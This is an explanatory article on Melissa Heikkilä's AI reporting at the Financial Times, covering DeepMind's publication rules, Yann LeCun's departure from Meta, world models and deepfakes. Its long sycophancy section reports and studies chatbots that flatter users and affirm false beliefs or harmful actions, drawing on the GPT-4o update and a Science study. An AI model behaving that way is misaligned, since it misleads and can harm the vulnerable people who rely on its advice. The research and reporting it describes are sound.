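# Melissa Heikkilä's AI reporting at the Financial Times

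## Her post at the Financial Times and how to read her reports

Melissa Heikkilä became the artificial intelligence correspondent of the Financial Times, the London business newspaper, on 27 January 2025. She has reported there on Google DeepMind's rules for publishing research, the departure of Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and bias in the AI tools that doctors use. The paper's wider AI coverage in the same period includes chatbots that flatter their users, deepfakes, what large companies tell investors about AI, the French developer Mistral, and the EU's AI Act.

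Much of this work is behind a paywall, so many readers encounter a report second-hand, in a reprint, a news site's summary or a research paper's references. These sources can leave out a co-author's name or the original headline, or blur the difference between what the reporters found and how others interpreted it.

Heikkilä began in general news, as a broadcast journalist and anchor at Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, and as a journalist at the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat. She wrote for the Europe, finance and international sections of The Economist and later became assistant news editor there. According to Talking Biz News, a site that follows job moves in business journalism, she first covered technology at Politico Europe, including digital tax, the gig economy, consumer policy and data, then took over AI and the weekly newsletter *AI: Decoded*. In that role she worked from London and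 travelled regularly to Brussels when the pandemic allowed. She joined MIT Technology Review in May 2022 as a senior reporter on AI and its effects on society. The Financial Times hired her from there, as Talking Biz News announced.

None of her Financial Times reports can date from 2024, because her speaker's biography for Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki, mentions an honour she received that year and still lists her at MIT Technology Review. Her reports are easy to misdate because some of the paper's 2025 work covers 2024 material. For example, its analysis of company filings appeared in September 2025 but counts warnings that companies wrote the year before. Her latest securely dated byline is from 2 January 2026, almost a year into the job, and doesn't show whether she has stayed in the post since.

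### Large language models, open weights and agents

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a chatbot, the model predicts a fragment of text, adds it to the conversation, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, called its parameters or "weights". A developer that offers open weights releases those numbers so that others can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Journalists often call this open source. Ostrovsky (2026), in *Mistral*, uses that term for "models anyone can download, modify, and run". The narrower term "open weights" is useful because a company can publish a model's weights and still keep its training data and code private.

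An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Usually a language model chooses a step, ordinary software executes it, and the model receives the result before choosing the next one. A chatbot might suggest three flights, while an agent would open the airline's site and book one. Mistakes matter more with an agent because it can act on an error before anyone has read it.

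### Reports that carry her name

Other people's citations are a quick way to check who wrote a paywalled article. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies govern the systems they use internally, lists the DeepMind report's writers in its references. *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives Heikkilä's name for the LeCun interview, along with the Financial Times headline and date.

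MIT News, the university's press office, credits the report on medical AI to Heikkilä and quotes her warning of "worse health outcomes for women and ethnic minorities". The same phrase is in the opening sentence of the Irish Times' *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities* (2025), so the two are almost certainly the same article.

| Date | Title | Co-authors | Kind of evidence |
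|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* | Stephen Morris | Unnamed insiders |
| 19 September 2025 (Irish Times version) | *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities* (Irish Times headline) | MIT News names only Heikkilä | Published studies |
| 2 January 2026 | *LeCun: 'Intelligence really is about learning'* | None | Named interview |

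The authorship of the filings analysis is harder to establish. The Irish Times' *Top companies keep talking about AI* (2025) reproduces the analysis and ends with a Financial Times copyright line, which doesn't show who wrote it.

A shared byline means that each person named is an author of the article and is responsible for it, but it doesn't show who found which source. The order of the names can also change when the article is cited. *AI Behind Closed Doors* lists the DeepMind report under Morris and Heikkilä, while *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a study of what AI companies and universities publish, lists it under Heikkilä and Morris. An "additional reporting" credit, which newspapers usually print at the foot of an article, goes to a colleague who contributed an interview, a document or a check but did not write the piece. An article that gave Heikkilä only this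 credit would not be hers in the way the DeepMind report is.

Reprints can also cause confusion, because the technology site Ars Technica republishes some Financial Times articles under licence, sometimes with a new headline. A reader of Language Log pointed out that the LeCun interview was free to read on Ars Technica. The web address of that copy begins with "computer scientist", words that aren't in the Financial Times headline. Anyone searching by headline could count one interview as two, or cite the reprint's date as the original's.

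### What each kind of evidence can establish

The DeepMind report draws on seven current and former scientists at the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before papers could be published. People who have submitted papers under the new rules are well placed to describe them, and outsiders have few other ways to learn about a company's internal review. But seven people cannot represent a whole laboratory, and readers cannot tell whether they worked in one team or several, which had already left, or whether any had a grievance.

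Publication counts partly support what the scientists described. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence of a broad decline in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, particularly steep at Google DeepMind. The counts cannot show why publishing fell, since moving researchers to product work could have had the same effect. The study refers readers to the article by Heikkilä and Morris for an explanation. Both sources therefore support a drop in publishing, but the claim of a competitive motive still depends on the newspaper's reporting.

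Later events test some anonymous claims more clearly. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave Meta and start a company, citing people familiar with the conversations. Smith (2025) relayed the story in Fortune the same month, but credited the first report and so did not independently confirm it. LeCun confirmed the story about a week later, announcing in a social media post on 19 November that he was leaving to found a start-up. In the January interview he discussed the exit and the new company with Heikkilä at length.

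Readers of a named interview know who is speaking and can weigh that person's position. LeCun could describe Meta's AI division from the inside, but he was also about to launch his own company and had an interest in how people saw the one he was leaving. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises his remarks about misleading test results for Llama 4, a language model that Meta released in April 2025. The interview is good evidence that he made the accusation, but readers would need the test data and Meta's reply to judge whether the results were misleading.

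A subject's view can also colour sentences outside quotation marks. Heikkilä's article describes AI research in the 1980s, when LeCun was a student, as "practically a dead field" and taboo among scientists. Readers of Language Log objected. One, who took an undergraduate AI course in about 1986, remembered funders still pouring money in. Another called the phrase an exaggeration but noted that the term "AI winter" dates from that decade. The passage conflates AI with neural networks, LeCun's specialty. Neural networks had fallen out of favour, but other branches of AI were attracting plenty of money in the middle of the decade.

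Reports based on published studies share the strengths and weaknesses of those studies. In one of the MIT studies that the medical article describes, many of the models advised considerably less care when the patient was a woman. A separate study by the same team found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and other models responded with less compassion to Black and Asian people seeking mental health support. Both findings are about what the models wrote. The worse health outcomes in the article's opening could follow if doctors or patients acted on such answers, but measuring that would require a study of actual care. The findings also apply only to the models tested, so the GPT-4 result is a reason to test its successors but doesn't establish how they would respond. The MIT News item is a poor guide to the rest of the evidence because it focuses on the university's own work, while the article covers a wider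 body of research.

Anyone can look up the documents behind the filings analysis. The Financial Times used AI tools to find mentions of AI in the annual reports that large US-listed companies in the S&P 500 index file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in transcripts of the companies' calls with investors. The tools also sorted the mentions into categories, and the newspaper then checked the results. Chris Cook, the newspaper's head of AI initiatives, told Snoddy in an interview for *Using AI to power investigative reporting* that the newsroom's main challenge in such work is to "keep your eye on the story". The published account of the method gives no error rate for the sorting, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

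A deeper limit of the analysis is that its documents show only what companies chose to tell each audience. US law requires companies to disclose risks in their annual reports, which encourages cautious language, whereas executives on a call with investors are making a sales pitch. The dating company Match, for instance, warned that AI "may in the future result in" cybersecurity incidents. Such a warning protects the company if something goes wrong, but it is weak evidence of how likely an incident is. Praise for AI on an earnings call is equally weak evidence that the technology has raised anyone's output.

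Viewers of a film about deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio of real people, can see or hear a fake and judge whether it would have fooled them. A convincing example proves that somebody could make one with the tools available at the time of filming. It doesn't show how often people meet such fakes or lose money to them, and viewers see only the attempts that the editor kept. Those frequencies have to come from surveys, police records or figures from the platforms.

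Most of these articles also quote people who had no part in the events, and other outlets then quote more of them. The Next Web's story about the DeepMind report centred on a warning from the head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, that the new restrictions would stifle innovation. That is one executive's forecast of the policy's effects. The seven scientists had described the policy itself, and their account could be accurate even if the forecast is wrong.

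## Reporting from inside Google DeepMind and Meta

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its own research group, in 2023. DeepMind became known for research that other scientists could read and use, including AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. On 1 April 2025 Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported that the laboratory had become much more reluctant to share such work.

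### DeepMind's publication rules

The seven current and former research scientists who spoke to the two reporters described a tougher internal review. Berkowitz writes in *Shifting Tides*, a blog post about the article, that authors had to convince several people before a paper could appear. Authors also had to wait six months if the paper concerned generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and DeepMind considered it "strategic".

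The history of the Transformer helps explain the embargo. Google researchers published this design for language models in 2017, and OpenAI later built its GPT models on it, as Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. One current DeepMind researcher told the reporters it was hard to imagine the lab releasing the Transformer paper today.

Some papers never came out. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists said DeepMind held back work showing weak results for Google's own models and work exposing flaws in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked papers on other companies' flaws because it did not want to look hostile.

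A company that delays publishing a new technique is protecting a trade secret, as most companies do. The accusation that it publishes only the comparisons in which its own model does well is more serious, because this would distort the evidence that customers and other researchers rely on. It is also harder to check, because outsiders cannot count papers that were never published.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. ITdaily reported that the company acknowledged the policy had changed. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that DeepMind did not block papers about security flaws, which contradicts part of the scientists' account. DeepMind's own reply is compatible with their account, since a laboratory can publish many papers and still withhold the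 few that would most help its competitors.

### Openness and departures since the report

Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, came close to confirming the competitive motive in January 2026. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure some work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. He was speaking about the industry and did not mention an embargo or blocked papers, so those details still depend on the unnamed scientists' accounts.

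Hassabis also thought that the retreat from open research was slowing the field down. People at other leading laboratories usually tell Albergotti that it isn't, because researchers often change employers and take their ideas with them. If they are right, secrecy hurts universities and small companies more than it hurts the large laboratories, which can hire people who know the ideas.

Companies' share of published AI research began to fall well before April 2025. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) finds that the industry-funded share has fallen 14% since 2020, and suggests that large companies may be moving to their own channels.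 Neither study isolates the effect of DeepMind's rules, but they make it unlikely that DeepMind was the only company to pull back from publishing.

Google still announces a lot of science. *Our latest research breakthroughs* includes AlphaGenome Atlas, a map of human DNA, and WeatherNext 3, a forecasting model. This fits an embargo aimed at generative AI, where Google has its main competitors. It is also some evidence against the Iris.ai chief executive's fear that nothing like AlphaFold would be released so readily again. But an announcement may not include enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

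Many researchers have left DeepMind since the report. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) published figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where AI researchers and engineers work. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind hired only about two of them for each one who left, compared with about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. It made 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki relies on public information, which may miss some staff, and DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

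Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with the publication rules, and ITdaily's account of the original article mentions scientists who left because of them. But the five current and former employees Nolan interviewed cited cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock market listing. The leavers' destinations also make the rules unlikely to be the main cause. In the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, all of which have commercial secrets of their own.

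Individual cases are also hard to interpret. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026. A writer at Fortune (2026) who had interviewed Jumper many times doubted that he left for money and thought he must have seen a better scientific opportunity there.

There is firmer evidence that DeepMind changed direction. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the lab had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors, some of them to Gemini, Google's family of language models. Whether Heikkilä contributed to that report is unconfirmed. DeepMind confirmed the moves, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which also says that almost a quarter of AlphaFold researchers had left the company. A month later, Zeki counted 13 departures among the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors,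 so the two figures probably cover different groups. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* gives a milder interpretation, that AlphaFold had largely done what its makers built it to do and researchers elsewhere were already carrying it forward.

A newer dispute concerns what DeepMind's staff may say in public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report of November 2026 about contracts that forbid employees to disparage the company. Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion about the clause, and one called it a way "to basically intimidate people". Google says it does not hold people to the clause after they leave and that new hires now sign different terms, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The clause covers criticism, not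 scientific papers, so it doesn't confirm the 2025 report, but it does suggest one reason DeepMind scientists might speak to a newspaper only anonymously.

### LeCun's account of Meta

Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, had led Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (Fair) since 2013. Heikkilä's interview with him appeared on 2 January 2026. It is unconfirmed whether she also wrote the Financial Times' earlier report, *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to exit*, because the English text on the newspaper's Chinese site names no author. LeCun declined to comment for that story, and Meta did not immediately respond.

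The November story describes the reorganisation that came before LeCun's exit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had decided that the company was falling behind and shifted its focus from Fair's long-term research to releasing models and products quickly. In the summer of 2025 Meta paid $14.3bn to buy 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hire its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang.

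In the interview, LeCun called Wang young and inexperienced in research, though quick to learn, and objected to taking direction from him: "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." According to The Decoder's summary, the dispute over research predated Wang's arrival. LeCun said Meta's product teams had passed over his researchers' new ideas in favour of safe and proven ones. He said the recruits who came in 2025 were "completely LLM-pilled", while he was telling audiences that language models would not lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He was sure that many at Meta, "perhaps" including Wang, wanted him to stop saying this, but he did not describe being ordered to. He said staying eventually became "politically difficult".

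LeCun's most damaging remark to Heikkilä was that Llama 4's published results on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models, "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. If one version is best at mathematics and another at conversation, a company that publishes the best score of each under a single name is advertising a model that nobody can download. LeCun said that Zuckerberg was furious, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

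Meta had already faced questions about Llama 4 in 2025, when outsiders could not reproduce the model's scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta executive, blamed differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Such differences could explain why one version of the model performed unevenly, but they don't address the charge that Meta tested several versions. The Decoder's account of the interview includes no new reply from the company.

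LeCun is also a less direct witness than his title suggests. He has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He may have learned about the tests from colleagues, or from the public argument that followed the release. His account of the conflict over research is much stronger, because he took part in it.

### How a world model is meant to work

LeCun's alternative is a world model, which learns from video and spatial data to predict how a physical scene will change. He traced the idea to a book he read as a student, a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget. Chomsky argued that people have an inborn capacity for language, while Piaget thought they learn most of it. LeCun sided with Piaget and told Heikkilä that "we learn everything". A reader of Language Log objected that only humans learn a human language from hearing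 it spoken, so something inborn must help. The objection also applies to machines, because engineers still have to choose the structure that does the learning.

His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), builds on V-JEPA, an architecture he created at Meta. JEPA stands for "joint embedding predictive architecture". Training goes roughly like this:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers. This "representation" can capture that a cup is sliding towards the edge of a table and leave out the grain of the wood.
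2. A second network, the predictor, uses that list to estimate the representation of a part that the software has hidden.
3. The software encodes the hidden part too, measures how far off the estimate was, and adjusts the networks to reduce the error.

If x is the visible part of a video, y the hidden part, E the encoder and P the predictor, V-JEPA is trained to make P(E(x)) as close as possible to E(y). An encoder could easily achieve this by producing the same numbers for every video, but the predictions would then be useless. To guard against this, V-JEPA's designers encode the hidden part with a separate copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.

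A predictor used for planning must also account for actions. A robot that has to put the cup on a shelf would encode what its camera sees, and the model would predict the representation resulting from each of many possible sequences of movements. The robot would then choose the sequence that ends closest to the goal, make the first movement, and repeat the process with a new camera image.

LeCun argues that this makes such systems controllable. In remarks that appear in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he said that they can only accomplish the goals people give them. This guarantee is limited, because a planner can still pursue a badly specified goal, and the robot will choose the wrong action if the predictor is wrong about what an action will do.

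Other companies use the term "world model" differently. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes models that generate explorable three-dimensional scenes, whereas JEPA predicts abstract representations and generates no visuals, as Metavert's *World Labs vs Ami Labs* explains. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced the company's newest model in September. The model takes in text, images, video and 3D data and generates what comes next, which is close to how a language model works. A company can therefore pursue world models without accepting LeCun's view that the language-model approach is a mistake.

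### The dispute over language models

LeCun accepts that language models are useful but argues that they will never reason and plan as people do. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated this objection at a conference in July 2026. One of his reasons is that a small child learns that things fall, roll and break by watching and handling them, and much of this is never written down. Another is that a language model picks the next fragment of text, or token, without any built-in step that predicts what an action would do in the world.

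He has also argued mathematically, in lectures since 2023, that longer answers are less likely to be right. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being right. If e is 1 in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never right.

The weak point in LeCun's argument is the assumption that a model cannot recover from errors. A model can reread its work, notice a mistake and go back, or pass each step to a program that rejects errors. This reply stopped being theoretical in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's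 most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day. If errors had compounded as in LeCun's formula, no proof of that length could have been correct.

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, made fun of "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name that critics gave language models in 2021. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a broader conclusion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. If that is right, language models could contribute to superintelligence even if they never learn to stack cups, because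 they could help invent whatever comes next.

Marcus (2026), a sceptic, called the result amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and argued that the AI could not have done it alone. Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, because a proof checker can definitively test every attempt. A robot in a kitchen has no such checker, and it can't undo a mistake like breaking a cup.

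The proof still seriously weakens LeCun's general claim. It is very hard to argue that systems built on language models cannot complete a long chain of reasoning. The proof does not refute a narrower claim about the physical world and about tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. LeCun isn't alone in his doubts about the technology. The Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who felt he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. But one researcher's frustration is weak evidence of the technology's limits.

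A September 2025 Financial Times report on investment in world models linked the new interest in them to slowing progress in language models. Heikkilä has only an additional reporting credit on it. Later measurements do not support a lasting slowdown, at least in software. METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, measures how long the tasks that a model can complete half the time would take skilled humans. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so progress on physical ones could have been much slower.

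### AMI Labs' first year

LeCun told Heikkilä that early "baby" versions of his system would be ready within a year and full-scale ones a few years later. He had previously said the architecture could take a decade to develop fully. LeCun is AMI's executive chairman, and its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who had led Nabla, which makes AI for doctors. AMI has strong ties to France.

AMI raised $1.03bn at a pre-money valuation of $3.5bn from backers including Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures, according to The Sociable. It has also partnered with Nabla, LeBrun's former company.

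The technical record is thinner. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints (papers released before peer review) that LeCun's circle released in late May. Their results supported the kind of prediction that JEPA aims at but also showed that current models remain brittle. According to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models, told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans. World Labs, by comparison, had been selling its scene generator, Marble, since November 2025. LeCun has until January 2027 to meet his one-year target, and a "baby" version could be a research model, so the lack of a product does not yet mean that he has missed it.

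## Flattering chatbots, deepfakes, agents and company filings

In June 2025 Heikkilä reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all trying to curb sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Her sources worried that a chatbot that confirms every belief can be dangerous for vulnerable people. They also said that companies selling subscriptions gain when customers want to keep talking. An opinion article in The Straits Times the following month, *Some chatbots tell you what you want to hear* (2025), made the same commercial argument.

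### How human ratings can reward flattery

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its later answers. A typical version has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score that reflects how much people would like it.
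3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

If raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, the reward model learns that preference, and the third step can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions under which this happens.

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure their cold. The original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. Raters who see one answer of each kind prefer the agreeable one 60% of the time. In the most common scoring formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the raters' odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by e^(0.41β), where β measures how hard the developer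 pushes for high scores. The model agrees 27% of the time when β is 1, and 65% when it is 5. When β is 10, the raters' mild preference leads the model to agree with the false belief 94% of the time. If the raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, agreement would have fallen to 3% at a β of 5.

Raters may prefer the agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. The effect almost disappears when the original model gives the correct answer such a high probability that it hardly ever produces the agreeable one, because training then has few agreeable answers to reinforce.

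Shapira and his co-authors tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeable answers got a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

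As a remedy, the paper proposes subtracting points whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. That requires software that can reliably tell a soft endorsement from a neutral answer. The paper proves that its version of the penalty would change the model as little as possible, but does not test it in training.

### The GPT-4o update and the companies' remedies

OpenAI's account of its failed update to GPT-4o fits this explanation. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One of several changes was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

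Before launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company had no test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of those users' approval. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behavioural problems block a release, and to invite volunteers to try new models earlier. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to offer users a choice of personalities and to give more weight to their long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to satisfaction may not achieve much if people remain satisfied with a chatbot that flatters them.

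Heikkilä reported that DeepMind was training and testing its models for factual accuracy to counter flattery. Anthropic described "character training", in which its chatbot, Claude, writes several answers to a message and ranks them by how well they fit chosen traits, such as caring about the user's wellbeing. The company trains the model on these rankings instead of human ones. This avoids human raters' preference for agreement, but Claude's rankings could still favour agreeable answers because of its earlier training.

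Accuracy training doesn't help much when someone asks whether they treated a friend fairly, because there is no fact to look up. The largest study since Heikkilä's report is about this kind of question.

### The study of 11 AI systems

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, appeared in Science on 26 March 2026. The researchers gave 11 language models three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

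In each of the Reddit posts, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* (O'Brien, 2026) describes one case from the forum, in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree branch in a park with no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the writer "commendable" for looking for a bin. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home.

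Flattery of this kind is often hard to spot. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

The models' approval rate for the harmful actions was 47%, counting only answers that explicitly took a side. For a typical model, that left 1,432 of the 6,560 answers. The researchers report that the models were also more approving than people under other ways of counting.

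Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table compares participants who received approval with those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
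|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, the only one of the three that resembles ordinary use, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants still rated the flattering chatbot's answers better and trusted it more. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again, which supports what Heikkilä's sources had argued about incentives. Neither a more neutral tone nor a label saying the author was an AI weakened the effect on people's judgement.

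The comparison chatbot makes the results harder to interpret. In the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to their 2025 preprint. Part of the gap may therefore come from a harsh chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers had no neutral condition because they found that participants often read neutral answers as approval. They asked people right after the conversation what they would do, but did not follow up to see who apologised. All the participants were in the United States.

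The study's human baseline also drew criticism. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to Science from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter each other. The researchers replied that strangers with no stake in a conflict give one kind of advice that people commonly expect, and that their result also held when they used the judgements of paid online workers as the baseline. They left open whether a friend would be as lenient as a chatbot.

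The preprint dates the tests to between March and August 2025, so they do not cover the newest models. The team tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Sycophancy was therefore already common in ordinary chatbots, and restoring an earlier version could not fully fix it. According to O'Brien, none of the companies commented directly on the study when it appeared, though Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on sycophancy.

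### When agreement harms and when it may help

A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), includes the neutral condition missing from the Science study, a chatbot that presents several perspectives without taking sides. Its main finding is that, over time, people who get used to an agreeable chatbot find dealing with other people harder work.

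Warmth also matters more than the Science experiments suggest. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound friendlier, and that the friendlier versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. The two results are compatible because Cheng and her co-authors changed the tone but kept the advice the same, while retraining a model to be warmer can also change the advice.

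In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary model with three versions instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. But people who used the objective version rated it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

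In the same study, users did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which complicates the commercial argument. A company may lose approval by making its chatbot blunter without being able to gain any by making it more flattering. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions on policy questions, or in the quality of emails they wrote with the chatbot's feedback. With only about 50 people for each version in each task, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Policy debates and emails to a landlord are also less personal than a quarrel with a friend.

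The case for some agreement rests on what users say they need. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately sought affirmation and found it comforting. The researchers conclude that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake. But other users in the same forum said isolated people were the most likely to become dependent, and one person with health anxiety said the chatbot's compliance kept feeding the worry. The posts show that people value the comfort, but not whether it helps them.

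The worst outcomes arise when a chatbot comforts users by confirming what they believe. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for users' wellbeing, describes conversations in which people were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing. In these conversations, the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation when it could have offered a mundane explanation.

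A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes to separate helpful agreement from the harmful kind. LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy* that the group's experiment distinguishes a chatbot that shifts its factual answer towards the user's belief from one that gives the right answer in a flattering way. Encouragement might help a nervous new employee act on good advice, for example, while an experienced manager might prefer plain facts. The work is still under way, so this remains a hypothesis.

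### The deepfake film and AI agents

Heikkilä also presents a Financial Times video, *FT AI correspondent Melissa Heikkilä steps inside the world of deepfakes*. AIDIRECTORY, a website that lists AI tools, says in *Financial Times video shows how deepfakes are made and used* that the video shows how people make deepfakes and why others believe them. It compares a deepfake to a convincing forged signature for someone's face and voice. It mentions scams, invented evidence in online arguments and false stories during elections as possible uses, but gives no figures on how common they are.

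No Financial Times report on AI agents has a confirmed Heikkilä byline.

### What large companies say about AI

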